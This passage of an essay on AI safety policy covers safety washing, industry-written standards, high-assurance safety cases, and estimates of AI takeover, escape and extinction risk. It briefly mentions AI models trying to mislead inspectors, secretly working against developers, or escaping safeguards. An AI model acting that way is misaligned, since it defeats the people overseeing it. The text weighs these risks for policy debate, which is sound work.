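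The law is a better answer because it can bind a company that would never volunteer. But a Californian statute does little about a developer that operates beyond the state's reach, and advocates of a halt face the same problem on a larger scale. In the table, one careful company that stops alone cuts the total by only 20 per cent, and by less if a careless rival takes over its customers and staff. The laggard is therefore a reason for rules that bind everyone, whether they require audits or a halt.

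### Safety washing

Safety washing means making low-effort or symbolic safety gestures that improve a company's image more than its safety. The paper *Safetywashing* (2024) focuses on a narrower form, in which companies present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

If a safety score tends to rise with capability, a company can report safety progress without having done any safety work. For example, a new model may give fewer false answers than the old one because it is larger and knows more, and the company can then announce that it is more truthful. Judging that claim requires comparing the model with others of similar general ability. The paper therefore recommends that researchers work on properties that don't improve just because models get bigger. Capability gains can improve safety in some respects, but a company would have made them anyway, and they may create new dangers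 that the score doesn't measure.

More broadly, critics argue that modest measures reduce pressure for stronger ones. A legislator who has seen a safety framework, a system card and a signed accord may decide that the companies have the risks under control. The experiments on carbon taxes suggest that modest measures can have this effect, at least on questionnaire answers, and that telling people how little a measure achieves helps prevent it.

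Even people who push for safety measures sometimes value them mainly as signals. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many policies pushed by safety advocates, including some of the writer's own, had been mostly "kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged performance. The writer thought such policies could still be valuable as costly signals. But outsiders can learn something from a signal only if a careless company would be unwilling to send it. Incremental measures are designed to require little sacrifice, so adopting one is weak evidence of how a company will behave when safety requires much more.

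The effect of a safety standard also depends on who writes it. In a comment on *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), Shah argued that people who want to develop standards should join the companies or at least talk to them a lot, because outsiders know much less about what is feasible. He is probably right about feasibility, but a standard written by the people who must follow it is also the most likely to require what they were already doing.

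Ambitious proposals attract the same suspicion. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the Irish Times said companies might be seeking relief from a hugely expensive race, a comfortable cartel with friendly regulators, or a way to forestall outside regulation. Altman had said in July that any slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion, according to AFP. The Irish Times called the suspicions natural but still supported a slowdown, arguing that governments rightly regulate other industries that can do huge damage, such as banking and nuclear energy.

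That seems the right way to treat modest measures as well. A company can publish its test results to improve its image, and the results may still help someone find a danger. It makes more sense to ask what a measure would do if the company were careless. An auditor who can choose what to examine and publish the findings would cause trouble for such a company, but a pledge to take safety seriously wouldn't. Shlegeris made a similar distinction in his 2026 article when he advised people to steer a company's wish to look safe towards useful measures and away from "safety theater".

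### Are the demanding plans the optimistic ones?

Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt instead consider more demanding proposals too optimistic. They think safety researchers spend too much time on plans that would work only if companies were willing to give up far more for safety than they are.

Their main example is the high-assurance safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It starts with a claim, such as "this model won't cause a catastrophe", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that an auditor can find the weak points. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars already use safety cases, but that it was still largely unclear what one for frontier AI would look like. An AI model may also be harder to inspect than a reactor, because it might try to mislead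 its inspectors.

A "high-assurance" argument must show that very little risk remains. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean that a company's AI systems have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than a 5 per cent chance if they try fairly hard to defeat the safeguards. Greenblatt has used a stricter limit, a total chance of existential catastrophe below about 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime.

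In 2025 Greenblatt put the chance that companies would manage this at under 20 per cent if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years. One obstacle is protecting the model's weights from the most capable governments. Another is showing that the model isn't secretly working against its developers. Even with very favourable evidence on this, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of the danger only to around 3 per cent. The company would then need other safeguards that cut the risk more than tenfold to meet his limit.

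Greenblatt also doubted that a company that couldn't make the case would stop, because it might have to wait many years, which would end its chances as a frontier developer. He thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't stop, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. But the leaders of nearly every company can believe that theirs is the responsible one, and Greenblatt expected less responsible companies to reason this way.

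Shlegeris has suggested that the demanding plans get so much attention because both company staff and outsiders have reasons to talk as if companies would accept them, whether or not they believe it. Staff who said how little delay their employers would tolerate would make those employers look reckless. Outsiders don't want to make low standards seem acceptable, and they may hope that a large request will make a smaller one look reasonable.

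Some people still see uses for a safety case that no company can complete. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* collects views on both sides. One argument in favour is that safety cases give researchers, engineers and policymakers something to work on together. One worry is that researchers who set out to write a safety case will look for reasons to think a model is safe. Greenblatt thinks a less strict version would have a fairly small effect on companies' behaviour.

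"Optimistic" can mean expecting companies to do a lot about safety, or expecting the world to be fairly safe even if they do little. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are pessimistic about what companies will do, and they don't claim that small measures make AI safe. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if governments cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety, and 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He nevertheless recommended working mainly on the less ambitious plans in between, where a leading company uses a few months' lead to work on safety or a small internal team does what it can.

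These numbers are one person's judgement, but they help show what the choice depends on. Suppose the world is heading for the 75 per cent outcome, and a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of bringing about the international plan instead. The campaign then lowers the expected risk by 5 per cent of 68 points, or about 3.4 percentage points. A cheap measure that reliably lowered the risk from 75 to 71 per cent would do slightly more. If the campaign's chance of success were 10 per cent, it would lower the expected risk by about 6.8 points, much more than the cheap measure would.

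Events in 2026 suggest that companies and governments may do more than Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking for government help to make a slowdown possible. AFP also reports that the US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and that both companies complied until it reversed the orders. Signing a letter requires little, and the blocks were temporary, far short of the years of delay that a high-assurance safety case might require. Still, both are some evidence that political will can change.

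### Disagreements about facts and about tolerable risk

Most of these disputes are about facts. A company could let ten employees try the work and see whether they can do something useful without disturbing their colleagues. Researchers could plant faults in a model and record which safety measures catch each one, to see how much the measures overlap. Whether modest laws reduce support for stronger ones is also a factual question, though it is hard to study.

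The speed of AI progress is also a factual question, but the decisive evidence may come only when disaster happens. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Others give much lower figures. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, estimated the chance of extinction from misaligned AI within the decade at more than 10 per cent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives 5 per cent as the low end of the range estimated by David Dalrymple, a researcher who finds current models more aligned than he expected.

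If five independent measures together left 59 per cent of the risk, these figures would fall to about 30, 6 and 3 per cent. More evidence about audits can't settle whether even a 3 per cent chance of extinction is acceptable.

Whether it is worth delaying advanced AI to reduce the risk of extinction depends partly on what AI could do for people and on whose lives count. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should then accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

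People can also get used to a high risk. Shlegeris once presented a plan that left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI takeover. His view of the facts hadn't changed, but he later wrote that he had lost sight of how terrible this was, partly because his own estimate used to be much higher and he spent so much time arguing with people who still had much higher estimates.

At the other extreme, wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This is mainly a value judgement, but it also depends on wolajacy's prediction that a pause would frighten investors so badly that progress might be very hard to restart. If development could instead resume once researchers had better safeguards, a pause would only delay superintelligence, and far fewer people would accept a 3 per cent chance of extinction to avoid a delay.
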